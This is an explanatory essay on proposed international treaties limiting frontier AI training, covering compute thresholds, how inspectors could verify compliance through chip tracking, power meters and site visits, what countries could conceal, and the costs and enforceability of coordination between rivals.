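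The treaty would also ban research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run too small to need approval could produce a model as capable as one from a run the treaty would ban today. To enforce the ban, officials would interview researchers and track their jobs. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, so monitoring them might be possible, but anyone with a computer could come up with a useful idea.

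Whether the treaty is worthwhile depends mostly on how likely superintelligence is to be disastrous. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%, and that no government would accept such a risk elsewhere. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand would probably prefer a much less demanding agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for the treaty, and suggest building up to it in stages.

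Other proposals set quite different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans, four of which specify a ban. The limits range from MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times as much. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) finds that treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than existing laws. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires extra precautions for models above 10²⁵ FLOP but does not ban them.

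In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed another kind of limit, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For about ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips for inference, which means running a finished model. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group explain that this would take advantage of bottlenecks in the supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and each one travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Inspectors might therefore have only a few factories and suppliers to watch. But the plan also depends on phasing out the training chips that companies already own, and on engineers ensuring that nobody can train models efficiently on the new ones.

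### How would inspectors check?

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. To verify a limit on training, inspectors would have to find the chips, account for their use and visit the sites.

**Finding the chips.** MIRI's draft gives each country 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have to register. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a registered data centre. This is feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced chips, and three companies make the special memory they need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also relies mainly on tracking chips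 and their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres.

Chips that companies have already bought are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators to trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. China is also developing its own chip industry, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as to TSMC.

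The operator of a data centre would declare what work its chips had done, and inspectors would check the declaration against the chips' capacity. If the chips could have done 100 units of work and the operator declared 60, it would have to show that they were idle for the rest of the time. Inspectors could also rerun some of the declared work to see whether they got the same result.

Power meters could help detect undeclared training, because training and inference use electricity in different patterns. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can detect training that an operator has hidden among declared inference. The best disguise it tested escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, but required 93% more computing. A frontier training run lasts much longer than a day, so its chance of escaping detection would probably be lower.

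Inspectors would count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to make sure none left. If a member suspected an undeclared site, it could ask for a challenge inspection. MIRI's draft requires the host country to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council must first agree unanimously, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would at least make the other side suspicious, and an agreement could treat it as a violation.

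Rivals may also disagree about how many visits to allow. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the difference between the American and Soviet positions on a complete nuclear test ban came down to the number of yearly inspections. The United States wanted seven, and the Soviet Union offered three. Later that year they settled for a partial ban that excluded underground tests, which were hard to detect from abroad.

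*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six sets of methods that could eventually back one another up. The table combines its findings with those of the other studies.

| Method | Ready now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Yes, if the host country gives access | Inspectors have to know about the site |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Yes | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
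| Satellite images | Yes, for large sites | Small data centres look like ordinary buildings |
| Power meters and taps on the cables between chips | Only in part | Operators may find ways to disguise their work |
| Security features inside the chips | No, ideal versions may take two to five years | Researchers have often broken such features, and companies might have to replace millions of chips |

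Baker and colleagues expect that countries will be able to get round the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that treaty bodies and national regulators need quite different things from hardware. If an American company tampers with its meters, American police can investigate, but a foreign inspector has to consider that the government may be helping the company.

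Countries are also reluctant to accept inspection because it could expose their secrets. Confidential computing might help by letting one side test the other's model and see only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues think current versions could probably be hacked.

### What could a country hide?

Satellites mostly find data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one program for detecting data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. A country that deliberately conceals a site might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

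Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If larger clusters were equally efficient, they would reach the lowest and highest proposed limits in the following times.

| Hidden H100s | Chance of escaping notice | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Very good | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Good | 12 days | 32 years |
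| 10,000 | Fair, with careful concealment | Just over a day | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Poor | 3 hours | 4 months |

A country could secretly exceed MIRI's limit with a single container of chips, but it would need one of the world's larger data centres to exceed the highest limit in a reasonable time. A lower limit prevents more danger if everyone complies, but it makes compliance harder to verify. A first agreement would be easier to trust if it set a limit that nobody could exceed without an enormous data centre.

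Cheating just above the low limit might not matter much at first, because the resulting model would be roughly as capable as models that anyone can already download. It would matter more as algorithms improved. Better algorithms would eventually undermine a high limit too, so members would have to keep lowering it until cheats could again avoid detection.

Koopmanschap and Barten assess only what is technically possible, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Intelligence agencies may also be able to find much smaller sites than public researchers can.

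### What would coordination cost?

Bengio and colleagues' International AI Safety Report mentions loss of sovereignty and of room to experiment as drawbacks of international coordination. Under mutual recognition, a country would lose little sovereignty, mainly the right to repeat a test. *International Governance of Civilian AI* proposes letting each country write its own laws if they meet the standard. Countries would give up much more under MIRI's draft, because a Chinese inspector could veto a training run in Texas. India or Brazil would give up even more, because they would have to accept decisions by a council on which they might have no seat.

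Countries also learn from one another's mistakes. If California and New York give companies different deadlines for reporting accidents, officials can see which deadline produces better reports. A treaty that fixed one deadline for everyone would prevent that comparison. Members can keep some of this variety by agreeing on a result, such as prompt warnings to victims, and letting each country decide how to achieve it.

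*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds international governance inadequate and proposes that governments authorise several competing private regulators. A developer that followed its regulator's rules would receive legal protection, which the regulator could revoke. Competition would encourage regulators to try new methods and keep costs down. But developers might choose the most lenient regulator, so governments would still have to supervise the regulators. The scheme also wouldn't restrain a country that authorised only lenient ones.

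Another worry is that an agreement acceptable to everyone will require almost nothing. A small group can agree on stricter rules but, as in the ten-country example, may be too small to survive. Members could start with a modest standard and set dates for tightening it. The ozone treaty became stricter over time, although its members had better substitutes, which AI developers may not have.

Large companies may also write the rules to suit themselves. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) warns of a "democratic deficit" when governments leave detailed standards to international industry bodies. A frontier developer can send several engineers to every meeting, while a start-up or consumer group may have no one to send. Governments could pay for independent experts to attend, publish drafts for comment and exempt small developers from the most expensive requirements. A limit on training would restrict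 the largest developers most, but it could also protect them, since they could go on selling models that no newcomer was allowed to match.

Treaties are slow, and AI changes within months. Negotiators can reduce this problem by letting officials change the technical details. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a computing limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a proposed treaty whose members would meet at least once a year to review the limit. Both methods speed up changes by giving national legislatures less control over the agreement.

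### Can rivals enforce a treaty?

In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview with Shapira, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He adds that the United States can't yet verify with confidence that China has stopped. He and his brother Edouard expect Trump and Xi to negotiate a slowdown only after a deadly AI accident, and want the means to enforce it ready by then.

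The Senate is an obstacle to a treaty, but not to every agreement. The bank capital accord wasn't a treaty, and neither is the incident channel. But China knows that a president who can make a promise without the Senate can usually withdraw it just as easily.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary draft by a single author, argues that AI is much harder to control than nuclear weapons because the same systems serve civilian and military purposes, entry is cheap and verification is impossible. The point about shared purposes is strong, since no government can give up military AI and keep all the civilian benefits. The claims about entry and verification are too sweeping for frontier models, which still need huge numbers of specialised chips that inspectors have some chance of finding.

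If either the United States or China cheated, the other could speed up its own work or impose sanctions. That threat might be enough to deter cheating, even though no court could force either country to obey. Deterrence works best for rules that are easy to check and that neither country gains much by breaking, such as a duty to test models before release. A low limit on training would be the hardest rule to enforce this way, because a country could break it in secret and might gain a decisive advantage.

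Governments could also reward compliance and rely less on threats. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign customers used American chips, it could replace some blanket export bans with narrower rules. Chinese companies that accepted monitoring could then buy more chips, and American companies would have more customers. China would lose this access if it cheated, which would give it a reason to comply that the present controls don't offer. The monitoring would have to be reliable before any American government risked relaxing the bans, and Beijing would have to believe that the next administration would keep the bargain.
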